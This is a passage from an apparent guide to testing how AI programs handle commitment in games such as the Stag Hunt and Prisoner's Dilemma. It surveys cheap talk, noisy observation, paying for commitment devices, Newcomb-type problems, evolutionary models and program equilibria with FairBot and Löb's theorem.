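In the other stag hunts, the limit on *e* depends on what the leader would get by committing to Hare. With the big-stag payoffs, it would get 3 whatever the follower did, so Stag is better when *e* is below 0.7. In Aumann's table (9/0/8/7), a leader expects 7(1 − *e*) + 8*e* from committing to Hare and 9(1 − *e*) from committing to Stag, so Stag is better when *e* is below 0.2. Without commitment in the same game, Stag is better only when the chance that the partner will hunt hare is below 12.5%.

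Conditional commitment removes this risk. If the follower mistakenly hunts hare, the leader's rule has the leader hunt hare too, so the leader gets 3. A cautious program that can choose either kind of commitment should choose the conditional one in the Stag Hunt, since its payoff is the same when the follower replies correctly and higher when the follower doesn't.

A tester can pair a program with followers that make the wrong reply 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the time, and tell the program the rate. If the program must commit to either Stag or Hare in the main table, it should choose Stag at 10% and 20% and Hare at 30% and 40% to maximise its expected points. The risk of a wrong reply doesn't justify choosing Hare at 10%.

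People usually make the best reply to a leader's commitment. In an experiment by Huck and Müller, followers who saw the leader commit to its favoured move failed to do so 10.4% of the time. Some seemed to be punishing the leader for taking the larger share. A follower in the Stag Hunt has no such reason to punish, so the error rate there may well be lower.

### Announcing a move without committing to it

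If the rules still let a program play Hare after it writes "I will play Stag", the message is only an announcement. Whether the announcement should change the partner's choice depends on a detail of the payoffs that mattered little in the previous section.

Robert Aumann explained the problem in 1990 with his 9/0/8/7 table. A player who intends to hunt hare gets 8 if its partner hunts stag and 7 if its partner hunts hare, so it would like its partner to hunt stag. It should send the message "I will play Stag" if that has any chance of persuading its partner to do so. A player who intends to hunt stag should send the same message, so the partner learns nothing from it.

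This argument holds only if the hare hunter's payoff depends on what its partner does. In the main table a hare hunter gets 3 regardless (*c* = *d* in the notation of the previous section), so it has nothing to gain by lying. If *c* is smaller than *d*, a hare hunter does better if its partner hunts hare too. It would then be foolish to announce Stag, so the announcement should be more convincing.

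The economist Joseph Farrell gave a partial reply to Aumann's argument in 1988. He found the argument compelling if players choose their move before their message, but thought the matter was less clear if they choose the message first. A player who has announced Stag and expects to be believed does best to hunt stag, so the announcement can give the player a reason to follow through. Farrell and Matthew Rabin later wrote that they saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would help anyway.

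Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested Aumann's argument at the University of Manchester. In each of ten rounds, students played a new opponent. In some sessions both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer, and they remained free to choose differently. The experimenters used three tables in which a shared stag paid 1,000 points and a lone stag hunter got nothing:

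| Hare against Stag (*c*) | Both Hare (*d*) | What a hare hunter wants its partner to play | Messages announcing Stag | Agreements on Stag that both players kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 800 | Either | 86% | 137 of 148 |
| 900 | 700 | Stag | 81% | 32 of 130 |
| 700 | 900 | Hare | About half | 18 of 25 |

The first two rows strongly support Aumann. Students announced Stag about equally often in both tables, but they were far less likely to keep their agreements when a hare hunter could profit from deceiving a partner. Messages raised the share of pairs who both hunted stag from 2% to 70% in the first table, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in the second. The slightly higher threshold p* in the second table (0.875 against 0.80) probably doesn't explain the difference, because students played the two tables much alike when they couldn't send messages.

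The third row is more surprising. Students sent fewer stag messages here, even though those messages were at their most believable, and most pairs ended up hunting hare. Clark and colleagues suspect that the 900 for a pair of hares was close enough to the 1,000 for stag that many students didn't think stag was worth the trouble.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found almost the opposite in Barcelona. One player in each pair marked an intended move on paper, the other read it, and then both chose. Charness used three payoff tables in which a hare hunter wanted its partner to hunt stag, including Aumann's table with every payoff multiplied by ten. Both players hunted stag in 282 of 315 cases after a Stag message, but only 16% of pairs did so without messages. In Aumann's table, both hunted stag in 77 of 89 cases after a Stag message, and 17% of pairs did so without messages.

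Charness also tested Farrell's point about the order of decisions. In one treatment the sender had to choose a move before writing the message, and the receiver knew this. Most senders still announced Stag, but only 57% of those who did had chosen it. Two of the six groups settled almost entirely on Stag, two almost entirely on Hare, and the other two stayed mixed. In a conservative statistical test, these results did not differ significantly from play without messages.

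In a Prisoner's Dilemma control, senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases and kept the promise in 7 of them. This is evidence against the idea that the Barcelona students simply felt bound by what they had written, since they were willing to mislead a partner when it was clearly profitable.

The payoffs don't explain the difference between the two studies either. When Charness used the Manchester table, with *c* = 900 and *d* = 700, both players hunted stag in 101 of 120 pairs. But in Barcelona only one player in each pair sent a message, which was handwritten, while in Manchester both sent messages at once by computer. The students may also have had different expectations of each other. Charness leaves the question open. One-way messages don't always work better. In an earlier experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues with the 800/800 table, 53% of pairs hunted stag with one-way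 messages and 90% with two-way messages.

Aumann's argument shows that a Stag message need not be informative, but people often treat it as informative and are often right. A tester shouldn't assume that a program will do the same. The tester can ask for the message before or after the program has fixed its move, and should report which, because the order made a large difference in the Barcelona experiment.

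A binding commitment avoids this difficulty. In Aumann's table, a follower that sees a leader bound to Stag gets 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting hare, whatever the leader secretly hoped for. A tester can check whether a program understands the difference between an announcement and a commitment by running the same game with each. The Stag Hunt is not ideal for this, because a program that hunts stag both times may be trusting rather than confused. The Prisoner's Dilemma is worse, because a self-interested follower defects both times.

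Chicken separates the two cases better. A player who means to yield would still like its opponent to believe "I will defect", because it gets 4 instead of 0 if the opponent also yields, so the announcement is weak evidence of what the player will do. But a binding commitment to defect makes yielding the opponent's best reply. A program that yields to every announcement is easy to bully, and one that refuses to yield to a binding commitment scores 7 points less than it would by yielding.

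### When the follower may misread the commitment

Schelling's condition that the other side must learn of the commitment reliably turns out to be very demanding. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which has these payoffs:

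| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

C gives the leader one point more than S whatever the follower does, so both players choose C and get 4 if they choose at the same time. If the leader can visibly commit to S, the follower's best reply is S, and the leader gets 5.

Now suppose that the follower receives a report of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. The only equilibrium without randomisation is then the one in which both play C, as if there had been no commitment stage. If the leader always played S in equilibrium, the follower would know this, so it would treat a report of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader would then do better to play C and collect 6, so always playing S cannot be part of an equilibrium.

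Bagwell's result applies beyond this example, whenever the follower has a single best reply to each of the leader's moves. The noisy game and the game in which both players move at once then have the same equilibria in which neither player randomises. In the example, the leader loses its advantage in these equilibria because that advantage came from committing to a move it would not otherwise want to make.

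In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag together is already an equilibrium when the players move at once, so it remains one with noise. The leader plays Stag, and the follower plays Stag even if it receives a report of Hare, which it takes to be a mistake. But hunting hare together is also an equilibrium again, in which the leader plays Hare and the follower dismisses any report of Stag. With perfect observation, backward reasoning ruled this out, because no sensible follower would hunt hare after seeing the leader commit to Stag. Cooperation therefore remains possible but is no longer guaranteed. Similarly, in Chicken the leader can still get its 7, but there is again an equilibrium in which the leader yields.

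How seriously should a tester take the bad equilibrium? It requires a follower with very firm expectations. Suppose that, before any report arrives, a follower in the main table thinks that the leader plays Stag with probability *r*. Reports are wrong with probability *ε*. After a report of Stag, the follower should hunt stag if it is now at least 75% sure that the report is true, which means

*r*(1 − *ε*) ≥ 3(1 − *r*)*ε*.

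This holds whenever *r* is at least about 3% with 1% noise, or at least 25% with 10% noise. A follower that ignores a 99% reliable report of Stag must have been almost certain beforehand that the leader would hunt hare. A little noise should therefore rarely stop a commitment from working in the Stag Hunt, unless the program has learned to expect only hare hunters.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, defended commitment even in Bagwell's example. They pointed out that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. With 1% noise, the game has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower always plays S after a report of S, and plays S about 49% of the time after a report of C.

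This equilibrium is possible because a report of C is now equally likely to be right or wrong, since the leader rarely plays C and reports are rarely wrong. The follower is therefore indifferent between its moves after such a report. The leader is also indifferent, because playing C would get it the payoff of 6 only about half the time. It expects about 4.99 from either move, almost as much as the 5 it would get with perfect observation. Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as reports are right at least 75% of the time.

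Huck and Müller tested which equilibrium real players would reach by running a similar game with students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Leaders wrote their moves on stickers inside envelopes, and a draw from 100 numbered chips determined whether the outside carried a true or a false report. Followers could open the envelope only after choosing their own moves. The table shows how many leaders chose S, the commitment move.

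| False reports | Round 1 | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 (round 5) |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 (round 5) |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 (round 5) |
| 10%, longer session | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 (round 10) |

Bagwell's prediction did reasonably well in the first round with 10% noise and badly after that. Followers in the noisy games mostly took the report at face value. They played C after a report of S in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned that they could rely on this and committed more often. (Without noise, some leaders seem to have grown bored and switched moves for variety.)

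The experiment is clear evidence against the claim that noise destroys commitment in practice. It is weaker evidence for the randomising equilibrium, because followers who believe every report would behave in much the same way. The two explanations differ mainly in what followers do after a report of C, and the experiment produced few such reports.

Programs might not learn as the students did. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, analysed Bagwell's game under many kinds of mathematical learning process, and almost all of them allowed the outcome in which the leader has no advantage. Two trained policies could therefore reach that outcome even though the students didn't. This wouldn't show that the policies can't understand commitment.

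A similar problem arises if the follower has to pay to look. Once it is sure what the leader will do, it has no reason to pay to check, and an unwatched leader is free to do something else. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost of looking gives the players the same payoffs as if the leader's move were invisible. It also finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that commitment can also regain its value when players randomise, in contests where the follower can choose how accurate a report to buy.

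In the simplest test, therefore, the tester shows the follower the exact commitment for free and tells it that the message cannot be wrong. Otherwise, if the follower ignores the commitment, the tester can't tell whether it misread the message, doubted it or failed to reason about it. Testers who want to study noise would do better to add it deliberately at a known rate.

### Commitments that the other player never sees

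A tester could also give a program a secret instruction, such as "always play Stag", that it cannot disobey. The instruction changes the program's play but gives the partner no new reason to hunt stag, because the partner doesn't know about it. With the payoffs in the main table, the partner still has to be 75% sure that the program will play Stag before doing the same.

Economists have studied the same question for human agents. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a player can precommit by signing a contract with an agent who plays for it, if the opponent can't see the contract. Such a contract doesn't work as a precommitment if everybody knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and that the agent and the employer have the same preferences about income and effort. The opponent then has no reason to expect the agent to play differently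 from the employer, so hiring an agent doesn't change the equilibrium outcomes.

Katz adds that these conditions usually fail. Real contracts contain terms meant to motivate the agent or share risk, and these terms can commit the agent as a side effect. Suppose firms in an industry usually pay their sales staff by units sold. A competitor can then expect an aggressive salesperson without reading the contract. Something similar could be true of programs. If a developer trains a language model to keep its word for reasons unrelated to the game, an opponent that knows about the training has some reason to believe the model's announcements. This holds even though the opponent can't see the model's instructions and the rules don't make the announcements binding.

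## Charging for commitment, and agents that keep plans without it

The commitments in the previous section were free. If the tester charges for them, the highest price a program accepts shows the value it assigns to committing. Charging also helps distinguish theories of rational choice. Some philosophers and decision theorists argue that a rational agent can keep a plan without binding itself, and such an agent should refuse to pay in some games where other agents would pay a great deal.

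### The price test

Suppose a program can pay *k* points for a device that binds it to Stag and reliably shows the commitment to its partner before the partner chooses. In the main Stag Hunt (4/0/3/3), a buyer gets 4 − *k* if the partner makes the best reply. A program that otherwise expects both players to hunt hare would get 3 without the device, so it should pay up to 1 point. One that otherwise expects both to hunt stag should pay nothing, since it already expects 4.

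Many programs will be less certain than either of these. If a program assigns probability *p* to its partner hunting stag when nobody has committed, its expected payoff is 4*p* from Stag and 3 from Hare. The device is worth 4 minus the larger of these payoffs. The same calculation works for the big-stag table, where a shared stag is worth 10.

| Chance that the partner hunts stag anyway | Highest *k*, main table | Highest *k*, big-stag table |
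|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 7 |
| 30% | 1 | 7 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 75% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the main table, every program less than 75% confident in its partner should give up the same 1 point to commit, so the amount only distinguishes among more confident programs. The big-stag table is more informative because the amount falls steadily once confidence passes 30%. A program that will give up at most 4 points is 60% confident in its partner, assuming that it maximises expected points and trusts the partner to reply correctly.

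The tester should not tell the partner about an offer that the program refused. Suppose the partner learns that the program could have bought the device for half a point in the main table. Buying would have given the program 3.5, and hunting hare gives it only 3, so a sensible program would refuse only if it planned to hunt stag. The refusal would then reassure the partner as much as the device would have, and the program would keep its half point.

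In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the 2011 payoffs, the useful device is the conditional one, which cooperates if the partner does and otherwise defects. It is worth 3 points to a program that expects mutual defection, because it raises the payoff from 1 to 4. If the program assigns probability *q* to its partner cooperating anyway, its expected payoff from defecting is 1 + 6*q*, so the device is worth 3 − 6*q*, and nothing once *q* reaches one half. The program should refuse a device that binds it to cooperate unconditionally, even if the device is free.

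A program asked for the most it would pay for the device may understate the figure to get a bargain. To prevent this, the tester can ask for a limit, draw a price at random, and sell the device at that price if it is no higher than the limit. The limit then affects whether the program buys but not what it pays, so the program does best to name the true value.

### Two reasons to bind oneself

The best-known case of self-binding involves no other player. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. The philosopher Jon Elster made him the standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). The economist Robert Strotz had analysed the general problem in 1955. If a person's preferences change over time, they may not want to follow tomorrow the plan that looks best today.

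Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes a game in which a player rolls a hundred-sided die and has a 34% chance of staying in. A player who stays in gets either $2,400 for certain or a 33/34 chance of $2,500, depending on how a switch is set. Before the roll, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people prefer the chance at $2,500. After surviving the roll, many of them prefer the certain $2,400. Someone with these preferences would pay a penny before the roll to move the switch to the gamble and another penny after it to move the switch back. A player who foresaw the change of mind might pay to lock the switch instead.

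Governments also have trouble sticking to plans, for a different reason. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1977 that a policy can stop being the best one once people have acted on their belief in it. A government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain may announce that it will not protect houses there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better policy, and builders who foresee this will build. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes much the same problem for central banks that threaten not to rescue large banks. The authorities' preferences don't change in either case, but the authorities need to convince other people, who can work out what they will want to do later.

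The philosopher Edward McClennen set out this second kind of problem as a game, which Yudkowsky reproduces. Column moves second. With descriptive names for the moves, the payoffs are:

| | Column cooperates | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Row trusts** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row guards** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column gets one point more by exploiting than by cooperating, whatever Row does. Row foresees this and guards, so both get 2. If Column could commit to cooperating, Row would trust it and Column would get 3, so a commitment device is worth up to 1 point to Column. McClennen imagines that using the device might reduce Column's payoff by 0.2, to 2.8.

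Unlike Ulysses, Column wants the same thing before and during the game, which is above all to exploit a trusting Row. Yudkowsky points out that Row must also know about the commitment. Otherwise Row guards, Column cooperates, and Column gets 1, its worst payoff. A private resolution would have been enough for Ulysses, if he had been able to keep it.

A tester can separate these motives by selling a commitment device that the other player will never see. A program that buys it either is guarding against its own later choice or has misunderstood the game.

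### Keeping a plan without a device

Yudkowsky uses the term "sophisticated chooser" for an agent that foresees its own change of mind and takes precautions, as Ulysses did. McClennen thought an agent could do better by being resolute, which means carrying out a plan because it has adopted it. A resolute Column would get the full 3 points if Row could tell it was resolute. Yudkowsky thinks it would be better still for an agent to need no resolve, because its decision procedure gives the same answer whenever the agent consults it. Decision theorists call this property dynamic consistency.

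David Gauthier reached a similar position from moral philosophy in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) examines Gauthier's argument in detail. Gauthier compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever it expects to be best for itself, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates if, given how likely the other player is to cooperate, it expects to do better than it would if everyone defected. With the 2011 payoffs, it cooperates when it thinks this likelihood is above 25%, because at 25% the expected payoff from cooperating (4 × 0.25) equals the 1 point from mutual defection.

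Gauthier then asked which kind of agent it is better to be. Suppose everyone can see what kind everyone else is, and a fraction *s* of the population are constrained maximisers. A straightforward maximiser gets 1 from everybody, since nobody will cooperate with it. A constrained maximiser gets 4 from others of its kind and 1 from the rest, or 1 + 3*s* on average. It never does worse than a straightforward maximiser, and it does better if there is at least one other constrained maximiser.

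The argument depends on dispositions being visible, and it considers only two of them. Mintoff also reports the objection that Gauthier treats *s* as fixed, although the other agents are supposed to be choosing their dispositions too. Even if we grant Gauthier these assumptions, two constrained maximisers who recognise each other face a Stag Hunt instead of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They know only that each will cooperate if it expects the other to. This gives neither of them a reason to expect cooperation, so both may wait for the other forever.

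One repair defines a constrained maximiser as an agent that cooperates with other constrained maximisers, but this is circular. To avoid the circularity, the philosopher Richmond Campbell proposed testing whether the other agent would cooperate if it moved second and had seen its partner cooperate. A tester can run that game on a program and show the result to the program's next partner.

Constrained maximisation does not help in the main Stag Hunt. Mutual hare hunting has a payoff of 3, so a constrained maximiser hunts stag when it is more than 75% confident that its partner will too. An ordinary maximiser has the same threshold, and resolve does not make either agent more confident in its partner.

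### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

Someone can accept that being a constrained maximiser is beneficial and still deny that acting like one is rational. Two thought experiments illustrate this disagreement.

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to other philosophers in 1969, a very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the person to take both. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so the choice can't change what is in them, and the theory recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. It recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do that nearly always find $1,000,000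 in it.

Parfit's hitchhiker is a less contrived problem of the same type. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies will take the traveller to town only in return for $1,000 on arrival. In Arbital's version, the traveller values survival at $1,000,000. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, because the rescue has already happened. A traveller who reasons like this can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves. Arbital notes that evidential decision theory fails here too. In town, the traveller already knows about the rescue, so paying gives no further evidence of a good outcome.

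A device that made the traveller's payment automatic would be worth $999,000 to them, which is the $1,000,000 value of their life minus the fare. A causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem would pay the same amount, before the prediction, for a device that forced them to take one box, because it would raise their winnings from $1,000 to $1,000,000. Yudkowsky argues that all decision theories agree about this. They differ over what an agent without such a device should do.

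The causal theorist holds that being committed is beneficial, but that breaking the commitment is still rational for anyone who remains free to do so. On this view, the traveller who has reached town is already safe, and paying would only lose the $1,000. A predictor that rewards people who would act otherwise is rewarding irrationality, much as it might reward people for believing that the sky is green. The causal theorist also denies being inconsistent, because committing early causes the predictor to fill the box, while choosing one box later causes nothing except the loss of $1,000.

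Yudkowsky replies that the predictor foresees late decisions as easily as early ones, so people who take one box on the spot receive as much as people who bound themselves in advance, and they don't have to pay for a commitment device. On this view, an agent that needs to pay has a defect in how it chooses. The causal theorist can accept the arithmetic and still object that the late chooser received the money without doing anything to bring it about. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a rational choice must cause its good result or need only come from a way of choosing that reliably leads to one.

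Yudkowsky's mirror image of Newcomb's problem shows that the evidential theorist sometimes needs a commitment device too. Subjects in a trial drink one of two sodas, without knowing which. One soda gives them an unconscious taste for chocolate ice cream and earns them $1,000,000 after the study. The other gives them a taste for vanilla and earns nothing. Anyone who then eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Of the earlier subjects who chose chocolate, 90% had drunk the lucrative soda. After drinking, an evidential theorist will choose chocolate, because that choice is evidence that they drank the lucrative soda. But before drinking, they would rather commit to vanilla, because a commitment made then is not evidence about which soda they will get.

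### What each theory predicts about the price

The table gives the most that an agent should pay for a commitment device if it foresees its own later choice. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted.

| Game | Causal | Evidential | Timeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $999,000 | 0 | 0 |
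| Parfit's hitchhiker | $999,000 | $999,000 | 0 |
| The two sodas | 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| Main Stag Hunt, partner expects Hare and can't predict the program | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |

A resolute chooser or a constrained maximiser would also pay nothing for commitment in the hitchhiker's case, as long as the driver can see what kind of agent it is. Newcomb's problem is harder for them if they first hear of it after the predictor has left, because they have no earlier plan or agreement to keep.

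The last row matters when interpreting a low price as a sign of good character. If the partner can't predict a program's behavior, an agent that keeps its plans still has to prove that it will, and should pay as much for the commitment device as any other agent. A tester should therefore offer the device twice, once with a partner that predicts the program well and once with a partner that can't. Theories that make commitment devices unnecessary predict a price of zero only with the good predictor.

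A program that can keep its plans without a commitment device would pay nothing for one, but so would a program that had not understood the problem. The first kind still pays the driver the $1,000 after refusing the device. The second keeps the money, having misjudged its own future choice, and a driver who predicted accurately would have left it to die in the desert.

The tester can make the driver's prediction genuine by running a copy of the program through the scene in town and offering the lift only if the copy pays. But a program that assigns some probability to being the copy has an ordinary causal reason to pay, because its payment would cause the rescue. It would be cleaner to base the prediction on earlier runs, and to tell the program that the driver has already decided and that nobody will use its present choice to predict anything.

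Varying the stakes also makes sense. Nozick later suggested that people give weight to both causal and evidential reasons. If so, the evidential reasons would far outweigh the causal ones when a million dollars is set against a thousand, but might not when a rescue worth 3 points is set against a fare of 1.

### Populations that pay to commit

The price test assumes that a program can work out what a commitment is worth. Evolutionary models don't need this assumption, because their agents follow fixed strategies and tend to copy others who score better. A strategy can therefore spread without any agent understanding why it works. In *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, Han, Pereira and Santos (2012) asked whether agents that pay for commitments would spread this way in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

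The population has four strategies. Committers pay a set-up cost *ε* to propose a deal, cooperate if the partner accepts, and refuse to play if it doesn't. Plain cooperators accept every deal but never propose one. Plain defectors refuse every deal. Fake committers accept deals and then defect, and must pay the partner a penalty *δ* as compensation. When two committers meet, only one pays the set-up cost.

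In the main run, a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. Agents got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection or for refusing to play. With 100 agents, a set-up cost of 0.05 and a penalty of 4, the population was all committers 77% of the time and all plain defectors 19% of the time. Committing remained the most common strategy when agents switched strategies at random as often as one time in ten.

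Two conditions favour committers. Write *T*, *R* and *S* for the payoffs to a lone defector, to mutual cooperation and to a lone cooperator, with mutual defection set at 0. In a large population, committers gain on plain defectors if

*ε* < 2*R*/5,

and on fake committers if *δ* exceeds both

(*T* − *R* − *S*)/2 + 3*ε*/4 and (*T* − *R* − 2*S*)/3 + 5*ε*/6.

In the main run, this means a set-up cost below 0.4 and a penalty above about 1.04. For the 2011 payoffs, after subtracting 1 from each so that mutual defection gives 0, the set-up cost must be below 1.2 points. This limit is lower than the 3 points a reasoning player would pay for a conditional device in the same game, because committers also pay when a defector turns them down. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* compares this kind of advance payment with charging the proposer only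 if the partner accepts. A tester who sells devices has to choose between these rules and should tell the program which one applies.

Committers succeed partly because they can walk away from a partner that refuses a deal, which plain cooperators can't do. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) treats leaving as a separate move that players can choose whether or not they have made a deal.

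In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) added agents that cooperate when somebody else proposes a deal and defect otherwise. These free-riders benefit from agreements without paying for them, and they take over when the set-up cost is too high. Under a somewhat looser criterion than in the earlier model, committers persist up to a cost of two thirds of the gain from mutual cooperation. If they insist on splitting the cost with their partners, the limit rises to twice that gain. Free-riding is a reason to offer the commitment device to only one player in a price test. If both can buy it, a program may refuse in order to let the other pay.

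The 2013 model also compared committers with agents that pay to punish defectors without a prior agreement. When both strategies had the same small cost, punishers needed a penalty of about 14 to produce as much cooperation as committers did with far milder terms. At high set-up costs, punishers produced more cooperation than committers, because punishment also catches the free-riders.

Agents can save money by committing selectively. In *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, they arrange a deal only when they are not confident of the partner's intentions. This helps most when deals are expensive, but agents that trust too readily allow defectors to return. The price test relies on the same relation between price and confidence. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* finds that a high set-up cost does less harm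 when one commitment covers many rounds.

*Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) extended the approach to coordination. Two firms choose between a more and a less profitable technology, and each earns more if the other chooses differently. Unlike players in a Stag Hunt, who want to make the same choice, both firms want the better technology for themselves, so a deal has to include a side payment. In one example, the better technology earns 5, the other earns 1, and arranging the deal costs 1. If the proposer takes the better technology, covers the cost of the deal and pays its partner 1.5, both end up with 2.5.

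With such fair deals and a large enough penalty for breaking them, proposers do well if the set-up cost is less than what the two firms together gain by choosing different technologies rather than the same one. When competition between firms with the same technology is mild, commitment brings little benefit and can lower average payoffs. In groups of five, deals helped when the market had room for two firms with the better technology, but not when it had room for all five. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) studies a version in which a third party arranges the deal and each firm pays a fixed fee to join.

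The cost condition from the 2012 model also applies to the main Stag Hunt if both players hunt hare whenever one of them refuses a deal. Hunting stag together then earns each player 1 point more than refusing, so committers increase relative to hare hunters when the set-up cost is below 0.4 points. A program that reasons about the game and expects its partner to hunt hare unless they make a deal should pay up to 1 point. If a policy trained by imitation in a population of committers and hare hunters turns down a commitment device costing 0.7 points, the tester can't conclude that it trusts its partner. It may have learned to refuse because paying that much did not spread in that population.

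## Letting the programs read each other's code

A commitment device is useful because it shows the partner what a program will do. Letting the partner read the program's code can do the same without a device. If the programs can read each other's code, each can base its move on what it works out about the other.

### Program games

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs a move, and the players get the base game's payoffs for those two moves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so neither player can gain by changing only their own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) lists forerunners going back to 1984.

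A submitted program is a conditional commitment, because its author can't change it once the game has started and its move can depend on the opponent's code. The conditional commitments discussed earlier needed a leader and a follower, because two players who both adopt the rule "I hunt stag if you do" may still both hunt hare. In a program game, both players can bind themselves conditionally at the same time, but each must specify how its program checks the condition.

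CliqueBot uses the simplest check. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the main Stag Hunt (4/0/3/3), two CliqueBots hunt stag and get 4 each. If one player switches to a program with different code, the other player's CliqueBot hunts hare, and the player who switched gets at most 3. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium. The same is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who switches faces a defector and gets at most 1 instead of 4.

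CliqueBot is brittle because an extra space or a renamed variable is enough to make two versions defect against each other. Cooper and colleagues give the example of someone in a different community writing a slightly different CliqueBot. With the payoffs used here, each player would then lose 3 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 point in the Stag Hunt. CliqueBot also hunts hare when its partner always hunts stag, which earns it one point less than hunting stag would and leaves its partner with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a constant cooperator at least earns it 7 points.

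Tennenholtz used programs that compare code in this way to prove a much more general result, known as a folk theorem. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold it when it makes its best reply. The theorem says that a pair of payoffs is the outcome of some program equilibrium exactly when the players could produce it by randomising independently and each gets at least its minimax payoff. In the main Stag Hunt the minimax payoff is 3, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other player does. The equilibria therefore include outcomes between the two familiar ones, such as one in which both players hunt stag 90% of the time and get 3.54 each on average.

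Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar result in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) for players who choose commitment devices that respond to each other. In a two-player game, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its minimax payoff is an equilibrium outcome of the game with these devices. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) explain in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that Tennenholtz lets a program randomise while it runs, whereas *A Commitment Folk Theorem* lets the players randomise over which device to submit.

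These theorems describe what programs could achieve but don't predict what they will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reading code makes a cooperative equilibrium possible. The Stag Hunt has one even when programs can't read each other's code, so the theorems give a player no new reason to expect cooperation there.

### Two FairBots and Löb's theorem

FairBot searches for a proof instead of comparing code. In the Stag Hunt, it hunts stag if it finds a proof that its partner will hunt stag with it, and otherwise hunts hare. Suppose for now that it can search without limit and that its proof system proves only true statements.

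Against a program that always hunts stag, FairBot easily proves that its partner will hunt stag, and both get 4. Against a program that always hunts hare, no such proof exists, so FairBot hunts hare and both get 3. The hard case is another FairBot. Each hunts stag only if it can prove that the other does, so neither seems able to start. Critch and colleagues put a version of this question, with limited proof searches, to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. Around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

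In fact the two programs cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of S, then S is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove S itself. To apply it, let S be "both FairBots hunt stag":

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. Each FairBot will find it, and the proof shows that the partner hunts stag.
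3. Each FairBot therefore hunts stag, so S is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 follow from the programs' code, so the system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S. The FairBots find a proof and hunt stag.

Step 5 looks suspicious because it seems to produce a proof from the assumption that one exists. Critch and colleagues outline why this is legitimate. Logicians can construct a sentence that refers to itself, and the one used here is "If there is a proof of this sentence, both FairBots hunt stag." Suppose this sentence has a proof. The system can check that proof and combine the result with the sentence itself to prove that both FairBots hunt stag. The FairBots find this second proof and hunt stag. So if the sentence has a proof, both FairBots hunt stag. That is what the sentence states, so the argument has proved it. Since the sentence has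 a proof, both FairBots hunt stag.

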